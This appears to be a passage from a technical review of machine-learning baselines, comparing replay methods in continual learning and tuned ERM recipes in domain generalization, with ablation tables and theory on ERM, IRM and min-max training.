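Plain replay beat sequential fine-tuning and EWC by wide margins everywhere. O-LoRA, which stores no examples, gives each task its own small additions to the weights and keeps them at right angles to earlier ones to reduce interference. It was within 2 points of replay in the first two columns, but those O-LoRA scores come from an earlier publication. When Zeng and colleagues ran O-LoRA themselves, it scored 18 points below a replay method with a tiny memory. They used different data and kept shared settings the same for all methods, so O-LoRA may have been poorly tuned. Either way, the published scores did not predict its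 performance on a new benchmark.

GEM and adapters in a frozen network both beat replay on the biomedical tasks. The adapters averaged 72.5 percent, and GEM averaged 70.9 with the same five stored examples per task as replay. But GEM's advantage depended on the model. In a smaller test on one task order, GEM scored 68.8 percent with T5, 55.6 with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters and 38.2 with one of 0.6 billion. It did worse than replay on both Qwen models.

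The simplest weight penalty, which penalizes every weight equally for moving away from its old value, also did surprisingly well. It averaged 59.1 percent, compared with 48.1 for EWC. The experimenter must choose each penalty's strength, so a poor choice for EWC could explain part of the 11-point gap.

### How much a cleverer buffer adds

Hazard and colleagues then proposed SuRe, a version of replay that stores the examples the model predicts least well. It scored 72.1 percent on the 15 tasks, 3 points more than plain replay. But SuRe also divides the buffer equally among the tasks, which their plain replay did not. In a further test with 500 stored examples, they filled the buffer with an equal number of random examples from each task, added after that task ended, and scored 72.4 percent. Random examples therefore worked just as well, and the gain came from how the buffer was divided and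 filled.

Choosing hard examples helped slightly when both versions added replay examples at the same point. With 500 memory slots each, replay scored 73.1 percent with hard examples and 72.4 percent with random ones. Slowly averaging the weights during training raised these scores to 75.0 and 73.9 percent. Weight averaging, like SWAD in domain generalization, is a general technique that any replay baseline could use.

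The amount of replay mattered more than these refinements. With a balanced random buffer of 300 examples, accuracy was 73.4 percent when the model replayed one old example for every two new ones, and 66.6 percent with one for every 16. Training settings mattered about as much. When Hazard and colleagues switched to the settings from the paper on OLieRA, a rival method, SuRe without averaging rose from 72.1 to 77.3 percent. That is above the 76.3 percent listed for joint training, which is meant to be an upper bound, but the joint training figure came from an older publication with its own settings. On the four-task sequence, OLieRA still beat SuRe under the OLieRA settings, 79.6 percent to 77.1, without storing any examples.

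A test on larger models suggests the same conclusion. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks, including summarizing meetings, completing code and answering science questions. Its method stores old questions with the model's own best answers instead of the original ones. The model already assigns these answers a high probability, so training on them should change its weights less. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on a task from when the model finished learning it to the end of the sequence.

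| Share of earlier data replayed | Plain replay: accuracy | Plain replay: forgetting | On-policy replay: accuracy | On-policy replay: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.6 | 4.3 | 65.5 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 63.7 | 3.9 | 65.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 64.5 | 3.5 | 65.8 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 66.1 | 1.4 | 65.9 | 0.7 |

Sequential fine-tuning without replay scored 55.0 percent and lost 13.9 points to forgetting, so replaying 1 percent of the old data removed more than two thirds of the forgetting. Replaying 1 percent also raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points with the other two models. On-policy replay added another 2.2 to 3.6 points, depending on the model, which is a real advantage when the buffer has to be small. At 10 percent replay, it no longer had an advantage in accuracy.

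On-policy replay still halved the forgetting at 10 percent, but this was a small reduction in absolute terms, and its final accuracy was slightly lower because it had learned the tasks slightly less well. Average accuracy just after learning each task was about 67.3 percent for plain replay and 66.5 percent for on-policy replay. With eight tasks, this average is the final accuracy plus seven eighths of the forgetting.

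The same calculation shows that judging methods by forgetting alone can mislead. Self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from a teacher copy of itself, lost only 1.0 point to forgetting on the same tasks but finished at 61.2 percent, below plain replay with a 1 percent buffer. Before forgetting, it had reached only 62.1 percent, compared with 67.2 for sequential fine-tuning. Much of its low forgetting came with learning less, especially on meeting summaries.

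Chen, Zhu and colleagues call their replay baseline tuned, but they used one set of hyperparameters for every method and varied only the share of replayed data. A separate hyperparameter search for each method might have improved plain replay or the methods compared with it.

### Replay under a fixed training budget

The main drawback of replay in large models is the computation spent on old data, which comparisons with a fixed buffer don't show. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matched the number of tokens (pieces of text) each method trained on, so every old text in a batch took the place of a new one. The paper studied continued pretraining, in which a general language model is trained further on a large body of new text, here legal documents or German.

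The baseline was plain replay with a fixed share of old text in every batch. The proposed method lets that share vary. It scores twice as many texts as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores. An old text's score is how much the model's loss on it has risen since training began. A new text's score is how far the model's loss on it is still above that of a specialist model already trained on the new material. The share of old text starts at zero, because the model hasn't forgotten anything yet, and reaches 19 to 32 percent of the batch towards the end.

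Training Qwen3.5-9B on German text without replay raised its loss on general text by 0.419. A fixed 17 percent share of replay cut this rise to 0.035, and the adaptive method cut it to 0.028. All three runs ended with almost the same loss on German, between 1.790 and 1.796. The fixed share therefore removed about 92 percent of the forgetting, and the adaptive method removed about 2 percentage points more.

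The adaptive method had a clearer advantage on legal text. At the same loss on the new material as 10 percent fixed replay, it reduced the rise in general loss from 0.125 to 0.071 with Nemotron-12B and from 0.075 to 0.031 with Qwen3.5-9B. But a high fixed share of replay often preserved accuracy better on multiple-choice tests of general ability. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on German, its accuracy on these tests fell by 3.9 points with 32 percent fixed replay and 6.1 points with the adaptive method. Thede and colleagues suggest that their old texts reflected the Qwen model's abilities poorly, because its pretraining data aren't public and they had to use another model's.

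They describe picking the best fixed share after a full search as an oracle-like choice. This oracle is milder than the one in domain generalization, because a developer who has both the old and the new text can measure both losses on held-out samples. The search needs more computation but no forbidden data.

The adaptive method also takes extra compute. It first needs a specialist model, trained until it stops improving, and at every step it runs the current model on twice as many texts as it trains on. If a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a training step, as is usually assumed, this scoring adds about two thirds to the compute for training. With a specialist of the same size, the total is roughly 2.7 ordinary runs, which is enough to try two fixed replay shares instead. However, smaller models can do some of this work. A 9-billion-parameter model did about as well when it trained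 on the sequence of texts that a 4-billion-parameter model had selected, and the same approach worked for a 35-billion-parameter model. At that size the adaptive method becomes the option that needs less compute, though 32 percent fixed replay gave nearly identical losses.

### Long sequences and loss of plasticity

The language-model sequences contained at most 15 tasks. Over much longer sequences, a network may also become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Replay has no obvious way to prevent this, since training on old examples preserves old knowledge but doesn't restore the network's ability to change. Loss of plasticity may be the strongest argument against continuing ordinary training with a replay buffer.

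GDumb avoids the problem because it starts from new weights each time, and a frozen network avoids it because only the classifier has to change. But as the sequence gets longer, GDumb's stored images have to cover more classes, and frozen features may fit the later tasks less well.

### Memory, computation and privacy

Whether plain replay or retraining is acceptable depends on which limit the learner faces. Benchmarks have mostly limited the number of stored examples, but this often has little to do with memory. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up 3 megabytes, and all 50,000 take up about 154. RanDumb stores no images, but with 25,000 features its covariance matrix has 625 million entries. At 32-bit precision, the matrix takes up 2.5 gigabytes, which is more than storing the whole dataset for retraining would take.

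Even where memory is scarce, the number of stored images is a poor measure of it. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) used GDumb to test how best to fill a buffer of fixed size. Shrinking the images drastically so that many more fit raised final accuracy by 6 to 67 percent compared with the best replay systems. A benchmark that limits each method to 1,000 images, whatever their size, rules out this improvement.

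Retraining on all the data is harder to justify when compute is limited, but it doesn't always use the most compute. In Zeng and colleagues' measurements, joint training took about 2 to 6 times as many GPU-hours as sequential fine-tuning, depending on the model, while replay methods took 4 to 9 times as many. The replay figure is puzzling because the buffer held only five examples per task. Replaying one old example for every two new ones, as Hazard and colleagues did, should increase compute by about half, so much of the extra GPU time probably comes from the implementation. The joint training figure is also low because the model is trained only once. Retraining after each of ten equal tasks would require processing 55 tasks' worth of data instead of 10.

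Privacy and licensing limits are the hardest for the plain baselines to get around. *FETCH* (2024), which proposes storing compressed data for GDumb, notes that keeping raw data isn't always feasible for these reasons. Zeng and colleagues describe hospitals that can pass a model along but can't pool their patient records. Such a hospital can't replay another's examples or train on all the data together, however much storage and computing power it has.

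The case for specialized methods is strongest here. On the biomedical tasks, adapters kept 72.5 percent accuracy without stored examples, compared with 28.5 percent for sequential fine-tuning and 76.1 percent for joint training. A frozen network with class means is also an option, because the hospitals would exchange only those means and a covariance matrix. Rare diseases would still need care, since the mean of a class with one patient is that patient's data in another form.

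## Which parts of the tuned baseline do the work

DomainBed attributed most of the baseline's accuracy to a larger pretrained network, but its ablation varied only the network and the data augmentation. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) kept the ordinary loss and changed much more of the training procedure. It left the learning rate, weight decay and dropout at DomainBed's defaults, so its gains come from choices that most earlier comparisons had held fixed.

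### The ERM++ recipe

An ecologist with photographs from cameras A, B and C and a ResNet-50 would apply the recipe as follows:

1. **Stronger initial weights.** Start from a network trained on ImageNet with AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each image and rewards consistent answers. Earlier work started from older weights with a basic training recipe.
2. **Warm start.** The new output layer begins with random weights, and its large early gradients can damage the pretrained features. Train only this layer for 500 steps, then the whole network.
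3. **Unfrozen batch normalization.** Batch normalization rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance. Compute these from each training batch instead of keeping the values from pretraining. This adds noise, which can reduce overfitting.
4. **Averaged weights.** Keep a running average of the weights over nearly the whole run, and use the averaged network for predictions.
5. **Training length.** Hold out a fifth of the photographs from A, B and C. Each time the validation score stops improving, divide the learning rate by ten, and stop at the third such plateau.
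6. **Full data.** Start again and train on all the photographs, including the held-out fifth, with the length and schedule found in step 5.

Step 6 leaves no validation data for checking the final network, so the ecologist has to assume that the schedule still suits a training set 25 percent larger.

### The gain from each part

In the supplement, Teterwak and colleagues added the parts one at a time, in the order shown in the table below. The scores are averages over DomainBed's five datasets of ordinary images. The last column comes from a separate experiment that removed one part at a time from the full recipe.

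| Part | Average after adding it | Gain | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with unfrozen batch normalization | 63.7 | | |
| Averaged weights | 66.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Full data | 66.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Warm start | 67.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Training length from plateaus | 67.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Stronger initial weights | 68.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Unfrozen batch normalization | in every row | not measured | 0.6 |

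Averaging the weights helped most in both experiments. The smaller gains are less certain because they depend on which other parts are present. For example, using the full data, which has a quarter more photographs, added only 0.4 points on DomainNet in the first experiment, but removing that step from the finished recipe lowered the DomainNet score by 5 points. The extra photographs alone can hardly explain both results.

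The gain from training length came entirely from VLCS. On the other four datasets, this step changed scores by at most 0.1 points, which is surprising if training length really differed. Perhaps the earlier row already used longer training.

Some averages in the removal experiment also don't match the listed scores. With batch normalization frozen, the five scores average 68.5, but the table gives 68.3, so the drop in the average score may be closer to 0.4 points. Without weight averaging, the listed PACS score of 72.3 is about 10 points too low to fit the stated average. Weight averaging would still be the most valuable part whichever of those two numbers is wrong.

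### ERM++ against specialized methods

*Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022) introduced MIRO, which penalizes a network for losing information contained in the original network's features. Combined with SWAD, MIRO had the best average with ResNet-50 before ERM++. The next table compares MIRO with ERM++. With ViT-B, a vision transformer, ERM and MIRO started from CLIP's weights.

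| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| MIRO | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 68.1 | not reported |
| ERM++, same initial weights as the methods above | 67.6 | 76.9 |
| ERM++, stronger initial weights | 68.9 | 78.6 |

With ResNet-50, ERM++ beat MIRO with SWAD by 0.8 points, but only because it had better initial weights. When both started from the same weights, ERM++ scored half a point lower.

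Teterwak and colleagues also chose the AugMix weights by comparing four sets on the test domains, a mild form of oracle selection. This probably inflated the score very little, since the runner-up was only 0.1 points behind. The comparison also provided evidence against Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suggestion that accuracy on new domains depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet. One set of weights was more accurate than the standard set on ImageNet (80.4 percent versus 76.1) but led to a lower average on the new domains (62.3 versus 66.6).

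Adding MIRO to ERM++ raised the average by 0.5 points to 69.4, while adding it to plain ERM raised the average by 1.7 points. Much of the 0.5-point gain came from one camera trap, where accuracy rose from 48.3 to 60.8 percent. Accuracy at the other three cameras fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Plain ERM had scored 54.3 percent at the first camera, so 6.0 of the 12.5 points gained there recovered accuracy that was lost in going from ERM to ERM++.

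### A transformer baseline that was worse than no training

ERM scored 3 points lower when it started from CLIP's ViT-B than from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, even though the CLIP model is a much stronger starting point. The MIRO paper attributes the lower score to naive fine-tuning, which biases a large pretrained model towards the training domains.

Based on the scores in *ERM++*, CLIP averages about 68.3 percent accuracy across the five datasets without fine-tuning, 7 points higher than the fine-tuned baseline. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only on the camera-trap dataset, from 23.1 to 35.3 percent, and lowered it on the other four, so the baseline was poorly tuned.

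MIRO's gain over ERM was 12.6 points on the CLIP network and 1.7 on ResNet-50. Part of the larger gain therefore came from avoiding damage that better fine-tuning could also have prevented. ERM++ supports this interpretation because it scored 3.2 points above MIRO from the same CLIP weights without using MIRO's penalty. Its transformer version trains only the attention layers and uses an optimizer that limits how far the weights move.

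With ViT-B, ERM++ scored 17.5 points higher than ERM. The training procedure accounted for 15.8 of those points, and replacing CLIP with DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without text, added the other 1.7. The abstract's claim that ERM++ beats all state-of-the-art methods with both networks is too strong. When all three methods started from CLIP, ERM++ scored 76.9, CAR-FT, which also uses CLIP's text encoder, scored 78.5, and UniDG, which updates the network on test data, scored 78.6.

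### Why averaging weights helps

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the weights from every training step, starting when the validation loss first stops falling and ending once it has clearly risen again. This raised ERM's average accuracy on the five datasets from the published 63.3 percent to 66.9. About a quarter of the gain came from a better-trained baseline. Plain ERM averaged 64.2 percent in the paper's own runs, which tripled the length of training on DomainNet and so raised accuracy there from 40.9 to 44.0 percent.

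One explanation for the remaining gain is the shape of the loss. For example, a network with a single weight might have a low training loss anywhere between 0 and 10. Noisy training could move the weight near the edges of this range, to 0.4 at one step and 9.6 at another, which average to 5. If the loss on images from a new camera is low between 1 and 11, a network that stopped at 0.4 does badly on them, while the averaged network does well. Plots of the loss on PACS are consistent with this explanation, since ERM's solutions lie near the edge of a flat region and the averaged weights lie near its centre.

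Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, doubt that flatness is the whole explanation. SAM, an optimizer that searches for flat regions directly, averaged 64.5 percent in Cha and colleagues' tests, and combining it with SWAD gave 65.5, less than SWAD alone. This evidence isn't decisive, because Cha and colleagues measured SWAD's solutions as flatter than SAM's. But flatness also doesn't reduce the difference between the training and test domains, which remains in their error bound.

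Ramé and colleagues instead treat averaged weights as a cheap version of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. The two are nearly equivalent when the networks' weights are close together. For M networks and squared error, the expected error is then approximately

bias² + variance / M + covariance × (M − 1) / M.

Bias is the error that remains in the networks' average prediction. Variance measures how much a prediction changes from one training run to another, and covariance measures how far two networks deviate in the same direction. If the variance is 4 and the covariance is 1, averaging 20 networks reduces the error from these two terms from 4 to 1.15. If all the networks make the same predictions, the covariance is also 4 and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

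The formula also predicts when averaging will fail, because averaging reduces only the variance. Under simplifying assumptions, Ramé and colleagues show that variance grows when the inputs look unfamiliar, as with images from a new camera, and bias grows when the relation between inputs and labels changes. Averaging did not help on Colored MNIST, where every network learns to rely on colour.

DiWA averages networks from separate training runs because their predictions differ more than those of networks saved at successive steps of one run. It reached 68.0 percent accuracy with ResNet-50. A short version of ERM++ scored 68.4 percent starting from better initial weights, and Teterwak and colleagues estimate that DiWA takes 15 times as much compute to train.

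Averaging helps with model selection too. *Ensemble of Averages* (2021), the source of the simple averaging in ERM++, reports that accuracy on the unseen domain fluctuates during training even when validation data from the familiar domains don't show it, so an experimenter can easily pick a checkpoint that does poorly on the unseen domain. Averaging smooths out these fluctuations, so the choice of checkpoint matters less.

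### When a baseline becomes a method

Cha and colleagues presented SWAD, a form of weight averaging, as a new domain generalization method. Two years later, ERM++ included a simpler form in the baseline. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) then treated weight averaging, warm starts and attention tuning as separate methods and compared each with an ERM that had none of them. Whether specialized methods beat ERM therefore depends partly on which of these techniques an experimenter counts as part of ERM.

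A fair comparison should let both methods use the same parts. None of the parts of ERM++ depends on a theory of how domains differ, so any other method could use them. When Cha and colleagues combined CORAL with SWAD, it averaged 67.3 percent, compared with 66.9 for ERM with SWAD. Adding SWAD to both reduced CORAL's lead over ERM from 1.2 points to 0.4, and the smaller lead is the better estimate of how much aligning the domains helps.

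ERM++ may be too refined to represent ordinary practice, though. It was developed on the same five datasets used to compare it with other methods, so it could be adapted to them, just as a new method might be. A new method that scores below ERM++ could still improve on what most practitioners do, but its designers would have to show that it is easier to use or needs less compute than ERM++.

### Splitting test images by pretraining alignment

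Yu and colleagues had already raised the concern that ImageNet pretraining gives networks information about the test domains. CLIP's pretraining set is much larger, so it is more likely to do so. Teterwak and colleagues, in *ERM++*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for copies of benchmark images. They found near-exact duplicates for 7.5 to 9 percent of the images they sampled from OfficeHome, PACS and DomainNet, but for none of those from VLCS or the camera traps.

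In their 2024 study, having a similar image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. They therefore tested what they call the alignment hypothesis, that accuracy after fine-tuning depends on how well the pretrained network already connects an image with its correct label. To measure this, they compared CLIP's embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces for images and phrases. For a photograph I of a coyote and the phrase T, "a photo of a coyote", the alignment score is

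cos(I, T) = ⟨f(I), g(T)⟩ / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖),

where f and g are the image and text encoders before any fine-tuning. The score is higher when the two embeddings point in more similar directions.

Teterwak and colleagues discarded images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and above 0.40, where the class name often appeared as text in the picture. They divided the rest into two groups at 0.21. They split only the test images and trained every method on the complete training domains, starting from a version of CLIP pretrained on LAION-400M. The best single method was CLIPood, which uses CLIP's text encoder during fine-tuning and averages the new weights with the original ones.

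| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| Simple weight averaging | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with simple averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Without training on the test domain, no method exceeded 57.2 percent on the poorly aligned images. This is partly because these images are harder. They tend to show smaller objects, and some labels are still wrong, including 23 percent in a sample of camera-trap pictures with scores between 0.15 and 0.20. The model that also trained on the test domain lost 15 points on these images, but CLIPood lost nearly 28, so difficulty explains only about half of CLIPood's drop.

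Camera-trap images account for much of the remaining gap between CLIPood and the target-trained model, which is trained on data from the test domain. On the poorly aligned camera-trap images, CLIPood scored 19.9 percent and the target-trained model scored 83.2. Without this dataset, CLIPood trailed by 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones. On OfficeHome, a dataset of household objects, CLIPood scored higher than the target-trained model in both groups. Poorly aligned images are still harder in general, but the claim that every method struggles with them is much more true of camera traps than of household objects.

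The split also makes some gap inevitable, because Teterwak and colleagues placed the threshold where the accuracy of existing methods began to rise and measured alignment with the same network that the methods started from. An image with a low score is therefore often one that this network would misclassify anyway. Still, fine-tuning could have corrected more of these mistakes than it did. Among the poorly aligned PACS images, CLIP without fine-tuning misclassified 160. CLIPood corrected 62 of them but misclassified 15 others that CLIP had classified correctly. Among the well-aligned images, it corrected 70 mistakes and introduced 179 new ones.

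SWAD trailed simple averaging in both groups. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to SWAD choosing its averaging interval on the training domains. However, SWAD stops averaging when validation loss rises past a set tolerance, which their appendix lists as 6, while Cha and colleagues used 1.2 or 1.3. Unless the 6 is a misprint, SWAD may have kept averaging long after the network began to overfit.

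### What equal scores can hide

If every method starts from the same pretrained network, their scores may be similar only because they all inherited the same features. Suppose those features are enough to classify 80 of every 100 test photographs, and every method preserves them. A method that learns to classify 3 of the other 20 scores 83, and one that learns to classify 6 scores 86. The second method has learned twice as much from the training cameras, but it leads by only 3 points, which many published comparisons could not distinguish from noise.

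CORAL, the only feature-matching method in the table, scored slightly below ERM in both groups of test images, so splitting the images revealed no hidden advantage for it. CLIPood and MIRO with simple averaging beat ERM by 10 points on the poorly aligned images, but ERM used one default set of hyperparameters and scored below CLIP without fine-tuning in both groups. Simple averaging alone accounted for 6 of the 10 points.

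Networks can also score almost equally on a benchmark and differ widely on data that their pretraining covered less well. In *ERM++*, Teterwak and colleagues applied their recipe to FMoW, a collection of satellite images with few close matches in LAION-400M. On OfficeHome, the recipe scored 85.9 percent when it started from CLIP and 86.7 percent when it started from DINOv2. On FMoW, the scores were 48.2 percent with CLIP and 54.8 percent with DINOv2. A much smaller ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 48.1 percent on FMoW, about the same as CLIP.

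## Theory of when pooled training can be beaten

Whether any method could beat pooled ERM depends on how the domains differ, so each theoretical result starts from assumptions about those differences.

### When pooling aims at the right target

ERM has the right target if the best answer for a given input is the same in every domain. Camera traps roughly meet this condition, because a clear photograph of a coyote shows a coyote whichever camera took it. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization* (first subtitled *A Tale of Two ERMs*), call this shared best rule a universal Bayes classifier. When one exists, knowing the domain does not reduce the lowest error a classifier could reach.

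The model must also be flexible enough to represent the shared rule. Suppose the only input is an animal's size in the picture. At camera A, sizes run from 0 to 2, and every animal above 1 is a coyote. Camera B is closer to the trail, so sizes run from 4 to 6, and every animal above 5 is a coyote. A flexible model can learn both thresholds from the pooled pictures, but a linear model can use only one. If camera A supplies 60 percent of the pictures, the best single threshold is 1. This classifies every animal at camera A correctly but labels every animal at camera B a coyote. If half the animals at camera B are coyotes, the overall error is 20 percent.

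Giving the linear model an input that identifies the camera would remove this error, because the model could then shift its threshold. Zhu and colleagues prove that this benefit disappears as the models become more flexible. Their result concerns the best achievable error, though, and doesn't guarantee that a network trained on a limited number of photographs will learn the shared rule.

### Average error and worst-case error

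Pooled ERM minimizes average error, which may be the wrong goal. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give a counterexample with two classes. A steady rule has 30 percent error in every domain. An uneven rule has no error in half of the domains and performs at chance, with 50 percent error, in the rest. ERM chooses the uneven rule because its average error is only 25 percent. It would choose the steady rule only if more than 60 percent of the data came from the domains where the uneven rule performs at chance.

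The conflict arises because the model can use only one of these two rules. If the pictures show whether they come from an easy or a hard domain, a more flexible model could use the uneven rule in the easy domains and the steady rule in the hard ones. It would average 15 percent error with a worst case of 30, and ERM would select it over either rule alone. The counterexample matters most when the model isn't flexible enough or the input doesn't identify the kind of domain.

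Dwork and colleagues analyse a min-max version of ERM, which picks the rule with the lowest worst-case error across the training domains. Group DRO trains neural networks toward the same goal. Its lower average accuracy in DomainBed is unsurprising, because reducing error in the worst domain may require giving up accuracy in the others.

The min-max rule comes with a guarantee if two assumptions hold. Some available rule must have an error clearly below a threshold τ in every domain, and the training domains and future domains must be independent random draws from one population. With n training domains, the share of new domains where the error exceeds τ is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

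(d ln² n + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Here d is the domain shattering dimension, an analogue of the VC dimension for domains instead of data points. It is the largest number of domains that the available rules can split in every possible way into a group with error clearly below τ and a group with error above it.

The constant is unknown, but setting it and d to 1 and δ to 0.05 gives a rough idea of the bound's size. For three training domains, as in PACS, the bound is about 140 percent, which guarantees nothing. For 200 domains, it is about 16 percent, so the guarantee could be useful for a benchmark with many domains, such as the camera-trap data in WILDS. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter threshold, so a better algorithm could not greatly reduce the number of domains needed in general.

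### What IRM asks for

IRM has a different aim, which is to find features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Write Φ for the part of the network that extracts features, β for the linear classifier on top, and R_e for the risk in domain e. With E training domains, IRM solves

min over Φ and β of (1/E) Σ R_e(Φ, β), such that β minimizes R_e(Φ, ·) for every e.

The sum is the average risk, with equal weight for every domain. The condition requires that no domain could do better with its own classifier on the same features. If coyotes usually stand on grass at one camera and on rock at another, the best weight on the background would differ between the cameras, so the features must leave the background out.

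This condition is very hard to optimize directly, so practical versions of IRM replace it with a penalty:

min over Φ and β of (1/E) Σ [ R_e(Φ, β) + λ ‖∇_β R_e(Φ, β)‖² ].

The gradient ∇_β R_e is zero when no small change to β would lower the risk in domain e. As before, λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### How many domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when invariant risk minimization succeeds. In their model, each image combines invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with d_e spurious features, whose relation to the label varies by domain. Within each class, the features are normally distributed. Every domain supplies unlimited data, so small samples can't cause a failure.

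If the image is a linear function of these features and Φ is also linear, IRM finds the ideal classifier when E > d_e. When E ≤ d_e, its solution relies on spurious features.

An example with two spurious features, the brightness and greenness of the background, shows why. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The table gives their averages for coyotes, and the averages for bobcats have the opposite signs.

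| Camera | Brightness | Greenness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose the ecologist trains on A and B. Brightness alone or greenness alone would need a different weight at each camera, so IRM rejects both. But their sum has the same relation to the species at both cameras, so IRM accepts it as invariant. A classifier that uses only the sum gets about 0.2 percent of the training pictures wrong, which may well be better than a classifier that uses the animal's shape. At camera C, the classifier that uses the sum gets 92 percent of the pictures wrong.

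If camera C had been in the training set, no combination of brightness and greenness would have passed. Each training domain adds one equation that a combination of spurious features must satisfy, and the weights in the combination are the unknowns. IRM therefore needs more domains than spurious features. With three training cameras, it can handle at most two spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have many more spurious features than training domains. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature, colour, and two training domains, which may help explain why IRM could do well there with oracle selection.

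For nonlinear models, the guarantee fails even with many training domains, unless they nearly cover the range of possible domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a feature extractor that returns only the invariant features for inputs close to the training data, and all the features elsewhere. On the training domains it is almost identical to the ideal extractor, so its penalty is close to zero. In a domain far enough from the training data, it behaves like ERM, and its accuracy is close to zero if the spurious features' correlation with the label is reversed there.

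This proves that a bad solution can satisfy IRM's objective almost perfectly, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in their setting, and they extend the results to similar methods such as VREx. Their results support this conclusion in the nonlinear case and in the linear case with few domains. In the linear case with more domains than spurious features, IRM has the advantage under their theorem, because ERM would still use any spurious feature that lowers its average training error.

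### ERM in a repeated game

The same three researchers also found a setting in which no method can guarantee a better result than ERM. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, treat the problem as a game with many rounds. In round t, the learner commits to parameters β_t. An adversary then picks a mixture of the given domains, and the learner incurs the risk f_t(β_t) on that mixture. After T rounds, the learner's regret is

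Σ f_t(β_t) − min over β of Σ f_t(β),

the difference between its total risk and that of the best single predictor in hindsight. ERM, or a version of it with added noise, is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee a better rate of improvement as the learner sees more domains.

Different criteria explain why this seems to conflict with the steady and uneven rules, where ERM made the wrong choice. In a single-round game, the adversary's best move is always the training domain with the highest risk, so a cautious learner should use the min-max rule. A learner judged by regret can have some bad rounds because it can correct itself in later ones.

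Suppose an ecologist has seen ten easy and ten hard cameras of equal size, and ERM has chosen the uneven rule. If every camera added to the training data after that is hard, the two rules have the same total error after five more cameras, and ERM switches to the steady rule after the sixth. If the ecologist instead deploys the classifier once and never collects more labels, it keeps using the uneven rule.

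The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning it is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. A linear model with weight decay meets this condition, but a deep network does not. Another assumption is that every future domain is a mixture of the given ones, which a camera with a new background usually isn't. Rosenfeld and colleagues also let the mixture weights become slightly negative, as in REx, for example 1.4, −0.2 and −0.2. Predicting well for all such combinations doesn't require many more domains, but it is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general algorithm for it.

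### When the label rule varies by domain

In the cases so far, domains differed in which inputs occur or which spurious features accompany them. In posterior drift, the correct label for the same input depends on the domain. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two of five annotators rated a sentence about old people's appearance very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator is a domain, a classifier that sees only the sentence can agree with at most two of the five.

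Zhu and colleagues compare pooled ERM, which learns a function f(x), with domain-informed ERM, which learns f(x, m). The variable m is metadata about the domain, such as the annotator's age, and is also available to the classifier at test time. Both methods minimize average loss, so the advantage of domain-informed ERM comes from the extra information, not from a specialized objective.

The advantage depends on how often the best informed answer differs from the best pooled answer, and on how certain the informed answer is. Let γ(x, m) be the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. The reduction in error is at least the average of γ(x, m), counted as zero where the two answers agree, and at most the share of cases where they differ.

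For example, suppose two groups of annotators are equally common. For every sentence, one group says "positive" 80 percent of the time and the other says "negative" 80 percent of the time. Pooled ERM gets 50 percent wrong, while a classifier given the group gets 20 percent wrong. The gap γ is 0.6 and the two classifiers disagree in half the cases, so the lower bound is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 points, which equals the actual reduction in error.

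Zhu and colleagues also derive a simpler guarantee of γε/2. In this version, γ is the smallest gap, and ε is the probability that two random draws of metadata lead to different best answers for the same input. In the example, this guarantee is 15 points, half the actual gain.

They tested the idea on three kinds of data:

| Task | Metadata | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence, as a given annotator rates it | Demographic profile | 49.1 | 90.5 |
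| Star rating of an Amazon review | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| PACS, small DINOv3 network | Description of the style | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| PACS, medium DINOv3 network | Description of the style | 91.3 | 94.0 |
| PACS, large DINOv3 network | Description of the style | 95.4 | 96.2 |
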